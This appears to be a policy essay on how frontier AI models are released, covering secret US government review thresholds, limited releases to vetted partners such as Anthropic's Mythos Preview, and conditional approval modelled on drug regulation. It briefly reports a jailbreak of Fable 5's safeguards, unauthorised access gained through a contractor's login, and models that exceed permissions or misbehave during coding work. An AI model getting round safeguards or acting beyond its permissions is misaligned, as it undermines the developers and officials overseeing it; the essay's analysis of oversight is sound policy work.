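The US government has also set a standard in advance, but hasn't made it public. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The officials also had to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier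 model", and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

The threshold determines which models the government asks to examine for up to 30 days before the developer gives them to selected partners. It isn't a pass mark for release, since the order rules out any mandatory licence.

The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete, but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the testing metrics were secret too. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework by early September, and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy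 had also criticised it. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published the framework, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

### Whether developers can plan for secret criteria

Some developers can probably prepare for a review even when its criteria aren't public, because companies may still have seen them. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows what the government will examine can prepare the right evidence during training and allow time for the review. A smaller developer has to guess, or leave a month free in case its model is covered.

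The order offers a partial solution. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition, so they could get an early answer without seeing the test. But the answer would apply to a checkpoint, and later training could take the model over the threshold. Developers couldn't choose a sensible safety margin without knowing how close the checkpoint had come to the threshold.

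There is a good case for keeping the tasks secret. The usual reasons for secret test items apply, and publishing the tasks could also help attackers if they involve real weaknesses in important systems. Whether to publish the exact threshold is harder to decide, because a developer that knew it could try to make its model score just below it. But the government could publish the kinds of abilities it tests, how much effort its testers put in, how quickly they reply and how long the criteria remain valid. Every developer could then plan without seeing the tasks.

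Secrecy also removes much of the protection against moving the threshold. The public would have no way to know if officials raised it after seeing how a favoured company's model scored, or lowered it for a company they disliked. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, points out a related weakness, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside experts who could catch mistakes.

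The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. A second proposal is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for selecting partners who get early access.

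The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that adding an assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. The assessor needn't delay a release if it checks the benchmark before any model arrives, but having to check every result could easily use up the week saved by agreeing on the tests.

The research centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, since the Defense Department funds much of their work. Involving them also wouldn't reveal the criteria to developers. But it could make it harder for the agencies to change the threshold unnoticed, if they had to give the assessor a dated copy of the criteria before testing a model and explain any later change.

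## Limited release while outside testing continues

Unlike the designs described so far, a limited release gives a chosen group of outside users access to a new model before reviewers have finished. The developer continues testing and opens the model to everyone else later. In the invented schedule, the first users could have the model after seven weeks, once the capability tests are over. Testers would attack the safeguards and reviewers would make their decision while those users worked with the model. General release would still come after eleven weeks.

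Most people therefore wait just as long for the model. The developer gains four weeks of revenue and feedback, and the chosen users get a better model four weeks earlier. Developers can also combine limited release with the other designs. Checkpoint testing, rolling review and agreeing the tests in advance together brought general release forward to week six. Adding limited release could let the first users start after week three, when the bridging test ends.

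Users in a limited release work with safeguards that outside testers haven't finished attacking. The developer compensates by knowing who the users are, monitoring what they do and being able to cut off their access.

### Setting the terms

A developer planning a limited release has to decide who gets access, which version they get, how it will monitor them, and what result will let it widen access. In a hypothetical example, 500 hospitals, banks and software companies get the version intended for the public. The developer reviews every misuse alert within a day. It widens access once outside testers have attacked the safeguards for two weeks without finding a universal jailbreak and the safeguards block fewer than 1% of legitimate requests.

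The version that partners receive matters because they often want fewer restrictions than the public will have. If security researchers get a model that helps with hacking, the developer learns what the model can do for them, but very little about the safeguards it is preparing for the public.

A limited release has a condition for widening access, unlike a marketing preview, in which a company shows a product to favoured customers before a fixed launch date. If nothing that happens during the preview could delay the launch, the preview adds no assurance. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the way Anthropic promoted it "fear-based marketing", according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison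 took the opposite view in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Later evidence favours Willison, although a justified restriction can also be good publicity. Security firms checked some of the serious software flaws the model had reported and confirmed that most were real.

Limited release also depends on the developer keeping the model's weights to itself, since nobody can recall a published copy.

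The practice goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. It then released the larger ones in May, August and November, while outside research groups studied how people might misuse them. These stages limited the size of the model rather than the number of users, and OpenAI couldn't reverse any of them because it had published the weights. People still bring up GPT-2 when a developer holds a model back, as InfoQ (2026) noted in its coverage of Mythos Preview.

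### Choosing trusted partners

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the conditions for Google's early-access scheme for cyber defenders. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Admitted organisations can give access only to their own security teams, such as those that respond to attacks. They must track each employee's use and require phishing-resistant login, and they can't share or resell access. The German news site KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) adds that the programme has more than 650 partners and is aimed at governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms.

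Background checks keep out some unsuitable applicants, and individual logins and usage records help to trace leaks. But according to KIberblick, Google offers some partners zero data retention, which means it doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. A bank or hospital has good reasons to want this, though it makes Google rely more on the partner's own records to investigate misuse and learn from the model's mistakes.

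Anthropic chose partners largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of the organisations it added in June 2026, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new partners included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. These requirements matter because an organisation with a lot to protect may still have poor security.

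The US government has its own category of "trusted partners", which the June 2026 executive order on AI created. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the category has no explicit public criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. The Federation wants the criteria to depend on an organisation's function. An electricity company, for example, could then qualify because of the systems it runs, whatever its size or relationship with officials.

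### Three limited releases in 2026

| Model | First users | Start of limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more from June | 7 April | None, but Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations | 26 June | 9 July, after 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | A selection of cyber defenders | 28 October | 10 November, after 13 days |

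#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had used early versions of Mythos Preview since 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill could help both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic gave the model to only a few partners, for defensive work only. It said in the system card that its safety policy hadn't required the restriction. Government organisations and other outside groups had already tested the model for several dangers, including hacking and help with weapons.

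Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the access programme's launch partners. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

Outside testing continued. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

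The partners had meanwhile found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and people couldn't fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed only 75 by the time of the update, partly because many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. A capability test of how well a model finds flaws can't measure how long overworked volunteers need to repair them. Repair time matters for the timing of a general release, because attackers with a similar model could exploit any unfixed flaw.

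It is less clear whether these findings changed the wider release, because Anthropic had decided on the restriction before the partners started, and their findings supported it. Mythos Preview never became generally available. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic instead released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, and gave its existing partners Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. The limited release had become a separate, lasting form of access, and later Mythos models have also gone only to vetted organisations.

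#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the release would start with a small group of partners whose participation OpenAI had shared with the government. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman had told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that roughly 20 customers had approval on the first day and that OpenAI didn't name them.

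OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards stopped misuse and still let legitimate users do their work. Some safeguards pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, which can delay or block a harmless request. OpenAI also planned for outside experts to keep attacking the safeguards during the preview.

CAISSI (then CAISI) evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. This is the best evidence from the three cases that outside review during a limited release affected the general release. But Altman's description is too vague to show whether OpenAI changed the model, strengthened a safeguard or simply explained something better.

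#### Gemini 4 Carbon

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* that Google planned to give Carbon to some cyber defenders, then to more partners in the Fairwind Program, and to use their feedback to refine the safeguards before a wider release. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models. It gave no date for the wider release when it announced the model, according to KIberblick. Less than two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that Google was opening Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

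Thirteen days is enough time to adjust a classifier that blocks too many requests, but not to recruit people for a new four-week study, run it and act on the results. It is unclear whether a partner or a government tester found anything that changed the release.

Another problem, as KIberblick pointed out, was that nobody outside the programme could check the large improvements Google had reported in Carbon's behaviour, such as an almost 80% fall in alerts about serious misbehaviour during Google staff's coding work. A limited release can exclude the independent researchers who would be most useful. Anthropic said it wanted to add safety testers, infrastructure providers and software maintainers to its own programme.

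### Government approval of each customer

OpenAI complied with the request over GPT-5.6 but didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default". It argued that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the restriction as a short-term step towards general release, while working with the government on a process for future models.

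OpenAI objected to officials controlling access, not to limited release in general. In the same announcement, it said it was releasing GPT-5.6 in phases because tests can't cover every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI had a commercial interest in reaching more customers quickly, but its point about defenders is a good one. A hospital that officials haven't yet approved can't use the new model to find its own weaknesses, and it may face attackers who have something similar.

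One reason to involve the government is that officials may know things a developer would struggle to find out, such as that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service or that criminals have already broken into its network. But having officials approve every customer individually is slow. If one official needs half a day for each applicant, 20 customers take two working weeks, and 500 take about a year. The government could instead publish criteria, let the developer apply them, and have a few days to veto any name on the developer's list. This would keep most of the security benefit and make the start date easier to predict.

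### What real customers can reveal

Customers use a model on old code, badly organised files and jobs that last for days, and they notice problems nobody planned to look for. OpenAI's staff exposed new kinds of failure when they began using one of its long-running models. Outside customers use a model for a much wider range of work than staff do.

A limited release can also include many more sessions than a test, which makes rare failures more likely to appear. Suppose a model deletes the wrong files once in every 10,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of catching this. If 500 customers each run 100 sessions a week for four weeks, they complete 200,000 sessions, and the failure should occur about 20 times. The developer will learn about it only if customers report it or the monitoring system detects it.

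Customers are also the best source of information on whether safeguards are too strict. A security engineer can tell OpenAI that a classifier keeps blocking ordinary repair work, which testers focused on jailbreaks may not notice. But this feedback is only useful for the public release if customers use the same safeguards the public will get. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also get versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards. For Mythos Preview, the classifiers for detecting hacking monitored partners without blocking them, according to a system card summary also titled *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic could learn what a classifier would have flagged, but not how the partners would have coped with being blocked.

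### What a vetted group cannot reveal

A developer selects its first users because it trusts them, so they are unlikely to attempt serious misuse. If one user in 100,000 is a determined attacker, a random group of 500 people has a 0.5% chance of including one, and vetting should lower this further. Among 50 million users there would be about 500. A month without misuse alerts from the vetted group is therefore almost no evidence that the safeguards will withstand attacks after public release.

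Hired attackers can fill part of the gap if they get the exact version that the public will use. Developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Because so few people had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its bounty programme and its research into real attackers on generally available models. Its findings would apply to Mythos Preview only to the extent that the same safeguards worked on a more capable model.

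The developer could also add a stage between the vetted group and the public. In the invented schedule, it could give 500 vetted customers access in weeks 8 and 9, while testers attack the safeguards. If the safeguards pass, it could admit 50,000 ordinary customers in weeks 10 and 11, during the final review. If one in 100,000 users is an attacker, this larger group has about a 39% chance of including at least one. The developer would learn a bit more about real misuse, and its monitoring team could practise on a manageable number of alerts. But reviewers would have to agree to the extra stage before finishing their review.

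### How much a limited release reduces exposure

Releasing the model to 500 vetted customers for four weeks would create 2,000 user-weeks of exposure. Releasing it to 50 million people for the same period would create 200 million, or 100,000 times as much. If there is a 2% chance that the model has an undetected danger, expected exposure to that danger is 40 user-weeks in the limited release and four million in the broad one.

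Counting customers can understate exposure when the customers are organisations. If each of the 500 customers gives access to 20 employees, exposure rises to 40,000 user-weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software security company Contrast Security, thought thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through about 40 companies. A limit on individual accounts would therefore control exposure better than a limit on companies.

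Limited release works well against harms that decrease roughly in line with exposure, such as fraud and bad medical advice. It does much less against harms that need only one person or one session, such as a biological attack or a break-in at a power grid. Vetting makes an attacker less likely to get in, but cutting the number of vetted users from 5,000 to 500 makes little difference if the attacker is one of the 500. A model that acts against its instructions could also do serious damage while working for an honest customer, and partners who connect it to important systems may increase this risk. A developer worried about these harms needs to finish the relevant tests before anyone outside gets access.

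The risk of a model's weights being stolen doesn't depend much on the number of customers either. A thief needs only one copy, so the risk depends mainly on how well the developer and its cloud providers protect their servers. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own service and three other companies' cloud platforms. This was convenient for partners, but every additional place that runs a model needs the same protection.

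### Leaked and resold access

Mythos Preview also showed how easily access can spread beyond the chosen group. A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly started using it on the day Anthropic announced it. One worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was located online. They reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks later, when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

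As far as anyone has reported, the group gained access to the running model but didn't steal the weights. This matters because a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers, though only after noticing the leak. In this case, it seems to have been journalists who noticed. Such leaks should be easier to detect in a vetted release, because an unfamiliar account or location should stand out more among a small number of customers than among millions of ordinary users.

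Resold access is harder to spot because the account is genuine. An employee could sell a login, or a partner could build a service that passes strangers' requests to the model. Google can remove a partner for breaking its rules against sharing, and individual logins help it find the source. Usage limits on each account would also help, since a resold account will often be unusually busy.

Lindner considered a leak nearly inevitable and expected the risk to rise as Anthropic admitted more organisations. The developer should at least plan for a leak. In the earlier calculation, a leak that let 1,000 strangers use the model for two weeks would add 2,000 user-weeks, doubling the exposure. The danger would more than double, because nobody would have vetted those users.

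### Advantages for the chosen firms

Early access can be worth a lot of money to a security company, because customers who choose a supplier by its ability to find flaws will notice the head start. Anthropic's launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors may have had to wait. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. Google's security company Wiz used an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to find flaws in the programming language PHP almost two months before Argon's general release, according to KIberblick.

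The public benefits too. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, everyone who installed the update was safer. The case for favouring some firms is stronger when their work protects many others than when they use the model for ordinary business. Google's rule that only security teams can use the model limits the commercial advantage without reducing the protection. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was broader because companies could use the general-purpose model for all kinds of programming.

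Government selection adds the risk that officials will use access to reward friends or punish critics. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained about "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out" of the GPT-5.6 preview. There is no public evidence that officials chose those partners for political reasons. But without published criteria or a way to appeal, a rejected company can't find out why it was excluded, and even an honest official can't show that the choice was fair.

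Limited release may also exclude small companies, which are less likely to have the security team that a programme like Fairwind requires. Lindner worried that these companies would find it hardest to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. Developers could help them indirectly by favouring partners that maintain widely used software. Anthropic did this when it expanded its programme, adding many partners that maintain code other organisations rely on.

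### Pressure to widen access before the results arrive

Once some customers have a model, others ask why they can't have it. The developer's sales staff can point to its success with the first group, and a competitor may launch something similar. Each week without an incident makes the remaining tests look less necessary, even though a small vetted group was unlikely to cause one.

Announcing a timetable adds to the pressure. On the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI told customers that it expected general release "in the coming weeks". OpenAI waited for the government's approval, which provided a check on that pressure. Google set no fixed date for Carbon and promised wider access as soon as possible.

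Anthropic's timing was more surprising. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for the general release of a model with Mythos's hacking abilities. It released Fable 5 a week later, and a government export-control order forced the model offline within days. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards when it wrote that, but even so, outside testers could have had very little time with the finished set before the public release.

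Late results can change a developer's judgment. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic acknowledged finding, late in its evaluation, oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. Such a discovery would be much less useful if millions of people already had access.

The difference in exposure is also a reason to wait before widening access. Opening the model to 50 million people one day early adds about seven million user-weeks, more than 3,500 times the exposure from the entire four-week limited release. Letting 500 customers in early is therefore a small risk for most kinds of harm, but a developer can lose nearly all the benefit of limiting access if it widens access a day before a serious problem is found.

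To resist the pressure, the developer can write down the required results before the first customer starts and give someone outside the product team the authority to decide whether the model has met them. It should also decide what happens if the results are late. The safest default is to keep the limited release at its current size, since the first customers can keep working and testers don't have to rush. If a single user could cause the danger, even that may be too permissive, and access should end on a set date unless the results have arrived.

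## Approval with conditions and the power to withdraw it

In a conditional approval, reviewers let a developer release a model generally on incomplete evidence, and they can give the release an end date. They name the studies the developer must still complete, set a deadline for each, and state what will happen if a study is late or has a bad result. Unlike a limited release, which keeps exposure low by restricting who can use the model, a conditional approval can cover everyone. Its safety therefore depends on someone taking the model offline quickly when a study finds a danger.

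If the results of the human study in the invented schedule can come after release, the safeguard tests start in week 6 and the model is released after 9 weeks instead of 11. Running the safeguard tests alongside the study would also save two weeks, so conditional approval is more useful when the study takes longer. With an eight-week study, release would take 15 weeks if the steps ran one after another, 13 if the safeguard tests overlapped with the study, and 9 with conditional approval.

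Medicines regulators have approved drugs this way for decades, so there is a record of how often companies deliver the missing studies and what regulators do when a study fails.

### Conditional authorisation in Europe

The EU granted its first conditional marketing authorisation in 2006, and the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine later got one after its rolling review. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report on the first ten years, lists the criteria. A medicine's benefits must outweigh its risks on the existing evidence, it must address an unmet medical need, and the company must be likely to supply the missing data. The benefit of having the medicine immediately must also outweigh the risk from the missing data.

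The authorisation lasts one year. Under rules from the European Commission (2006), a company that wants to renew it must apply six months before it expires.

By mid-2016, the EU had granted 30 of these authorisations. Eleven had become ordinary authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two pandemic flu vaccines for commercial reasons. Regulators hadn't revoked or suspended any. EMA estimated that patients got the medicines about four years earlier on average. Companies mostly delivered their studies on time, with extensions of more than a year for only 11 of 87 obligations. Most of the studies were already running when EMA imposed them, which probably helped.

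Companies also got a faster decision when they asked for a conditional authorisation at the start. These assessments took 347 days on average, compared with 423 days when the idea first came up partway through, although the second group may have included harder cases.

More recent figures for cancer medicines are less encouraging. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed all 26 that received conditional authorisation in those six years. By March 2025, ten had ordinary authorisations, two had left the market and 14 were still conditional. The estimated median time to a final outcome was almost four and a half years. The lung cancer medicine sotorasib, for example, had a study due in March 2023 and was still conditional two years later.

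An annual expiry date also doesn't guarantee prompt withdrawal. In 2014, Translarna received conditional authorisation for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, even though its effectiveness was uncertain. EMA's committee advised against renewal in September 2023 because later studies hadn't confirmed the benefit. The company appealed, and the Commission sent the advice back. Citeline's *European Commission Dangles Conditional Approval Reprieve For PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna* called this a very rare move, prompted by scientific questions from national experts and a court ruling on impartiality. The committee repeated its advice several times, according to the charity Muscular Dystrophy UK, before the Commission ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025, 18 months after the committee first advised against renewal.

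### What happened to cancer drugs in the United States

The FDA's version, accelerated approval, dates from 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, the surrogate might be tumour shrinkage and the real benefit might be longer survival. The company then normally has to run a confirmatory trial.

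*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to track cancer drugs after accelerated approval. The study counted each use of a drug separately, because the FDA may approve one drug for several cancers. It had more than five years of follow-up for 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017.

| | Number of uses | Share |
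|---|---|---|
| **Evidence from confirmatory trials** | | |
| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
| Neither | 19 | 41% |
| No results yet | 7 | 15% |
| **Decision on the approval** | | |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

At least nine uses therefore gained regular approval without a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or better. Of the 48 conversions the FDA made between 2013 and 2023, 29 relied on surrogates again, and one followed a negative trial. Larger or longer trials might still find a benefit for some of these drugs. But as Cliff pointed out in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), once the FDA converts an approval, it has much less leverage to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

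The FDA has become faster at withdrawing drugs. Over the period Liu and colleagues studied, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who took cancer drugs while the approvals were still provisional. Of about 179,000 patients, some 30,000 (17%) took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Compared with waiting for the final trial, early access gained patients an estimated 76,000 years of life, more than two-thirds of them from three approvals.

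An AI model can also do a lot of good in the weeks before a study reports. But the risks of a cancer drug fall mainly on the patient who takes it, who is seriously ill and can weigh them with a doctor, while the victims of AI misuse usually haven't agreed to the risk.

### Makena's twelve years on the market

Conditional approval went badly for Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 after it reduced births before 37 weeks of pregnancy in a trial of 463 women, but required the company to run a second trial to find out whether it helped the babies.

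*FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) gives the timeline of the withdrawal. Results from the second trial, with 1,708 women in nine countries, came out in 2019, three years late. Of the women who took Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who took a placebo, and their babies did no better. The FDA's advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal that year. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.

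In March 2023 the manufacturer, by then Covis Pharma, agreed to withdraw the drug but wanted time to let patients finish their courses and to use up its stock. The FDA refused and ended the approval in April, about four years after the result, which had itself taken eight years to get.

Approval made the second trial harder to run. Many American doctors already considered the drug standard care, so a woman who joined the trial risked getting a placebo instead of a treatment she could get outside it. Only 391 of the participants were in the United States. Most of the others lived in countries where premature birth was less common, which gave supporters of the drug a reason to question the result.

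### Trials under way before approval

Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022 because some companies had been very slow to start their confirmatory trials. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some trials had no final plan or had enrolled no patients more than a year after approval.

The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* now requires the FDA to set the conditions for a confirmatory trial by the day it approves the drug. These can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The FDA can also require the trial to be under way before approval, and generally intends to, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). Companies must report progress on the trial every 180 days, and the FDA publishes the reports.

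The reform also set out faster steps for withdrawal. The FDA must give the company notice, an explanation, a meeting and a chance to appeal in writing. The appeal must go to the commissioner or someone who took no part in the proposed withdrawal. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the matter.

Experts disagreed about whether these changes would have helped with Makena. Joseph Ross, a professor at Yale, told Craven that they make such delays less likely. Daniel Aaron, a fellow at Harvard Law School, was less sure, because the FDA could still approve drugs on weak evidence and the faster procedure was still lengthy. Makena's second trial supports Aaron's doubts. It enrolled its first patient in November 2009, over a year before the FDA approved the drug, yet took almost nine years to finish. A rule that a study must have started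 is much more useful with a deadline for finishing and a penalty for missing it.

### Which evidence about an AI model can wait

A study can wait until after release if the developer can protect the public in the meantime by assuming the worst plausible result. For example, a human study of how much a model helps novices with biological weapons is slow, so the developer can assume the model is dangerous and install safeguards strong enough for that case, as Anthropic did with its expanded biology safeguards. The study will then usually confirm that the safeguards are strong enough or show that the developer can relax them. Occasionally it will show that the model is even more dangerous than the developer assumed, and the developer will have to withdraw the model.

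Conditional approval only works if the safeguards work, so they have to be tested before release. Alignment tests of whether the model exceeds its permissions also have to come before release, because the model could do serious damage in a customer's systems during a single session. Studies of how people use a model over several months have to come after release, since they need real users.

The table gives an invented set of conditions for a model whose human study takes eight weeks and is still running at release.

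| Condition | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the human study | Two weeks after release | If late, no new customers. If the result is worse than the safeguards allow for, the model goes offline within a day |
| Report on misuse and attempted jailbreaks | Every two weeks | If late, no new customers |
| Repair of any universal jailbreak | Three days after discovery | Until testers have checked the repair, only vetted users keep access |
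| Report of a serious incident | Two days after discovery | Reviewers decide within two more days whether to suspend the model |
| Renewal of the whole approval | Six weeks after release | Without a renewal, the model goes offline |

The first condition requires that confirmation come from the human study. Otherwise, the developer might rerun the automated questions that supported the release and ask reviewers to accept the results as confirmation, much as the FDA often accepted a second surrogate endpoint as confirmation for a cancer drug.

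The study should also start before release, partly because once the model is public, participants in the group meant to work without it can use it at home. Researchers can avoid this by finishing that group's sessions before the release date or by supervising everyone's work.

The six-week expiry reverses the usual burden. The FDA has to build a case for removing a drug, so delay favours the company. Automatic expiry instead gives the developer a strong reason to finish on time. But a safe model could also go offline because the reviewers were slow. To prevent this, the rules could require reviewers to decide within a week of getting the results, and extend the approval briefly if they miss that deadline. The extensions should be limited, or the expiry date would have as little effect as it did for Translarna.

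Frequent releases give developers another way to avoid the conditions. If a developer launches a new model every two months, it can neglect a study of the old one and argue that everyone is about to switch to the new one. It would help to bar developers with an overdue study from getting another conditional approval.

Conditional approval can also reduce the added risk from checkpoint testing. In the earlier example, testing a checkpoint raised the chance of releasing an undetected danger from 0.5% to 0.9%. If the developer repeated the full tests on the final model after release, and the tests worked as well as they would have before release, they would find the dangers that account for the extra 0.4 percentage points. The model would come out just as early, but people would be exposed to those dangers for a few weeks rather than indefinitely.

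### How much exposure a fast withdrawal prevents

Suppose 50 million people start using the model when it comes out after nine weeks. The eight-week human study, which began in week 4, ends two weeks after the release, at the end of week 11, and finds a serious danger. If the developer takes the model offline at once, exposure is 100 million user-weeks.

Now suppose the developer starts the study only on the day of release. The results arrive eight weeks later, and the developer and reviewers argue for another two weeks about what they mean. If approval is withdrawn at that point, ten weeks after release, total exposure has reached 500 million user-weeks.

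| | Results after release | Withdrawal after release | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study under way, consequence agreed | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 100 million user-weeks |
| Study starts at release, consequence disputed | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 500 million user-weeks |

Starting the study early saves six of the eight weeks, and agreeing on the consequence saves the other two. If the study has a 1% chance of finding such a danger, expected exposure is one million user-weeks in the first case and five million in the second. In the other 99% of cases, 50 million people get a good model four weeks earlier than if the release had waited for the study.

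Even 100 million user-weeks is 50,000 times the exposure in the earlier limited release to 500 customers. The developer could combine the designs by giving only five million people access until the study's results were in, which would cut exposure to ten million user-weeks. As with limited release, this would do little to prevent harm that a single capable attacker could cause.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

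A government order can quickly make a widely used model unavailable, as happened in the US in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that restricting use by nationality was difficult, so Anthropic cut off all its customers.

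The government hasn't published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026). Most of what is known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak. It understood the technique to be asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this revealed only minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before launch, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

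Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of the research by Amazon and also found no risks beyond those of other public models. Amazon is a major backer of Anthropic, so this wasn't fully independent either. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a mistake.

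On 26 June, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order.

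Makena stayed on sale for about four years after its trial failed, whereas Fable 5 was withdrawn almost as soon as the government objected. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off at any time, so how quickly it withdraws the model depends mainly on how long people take to find a problem and agree to act.

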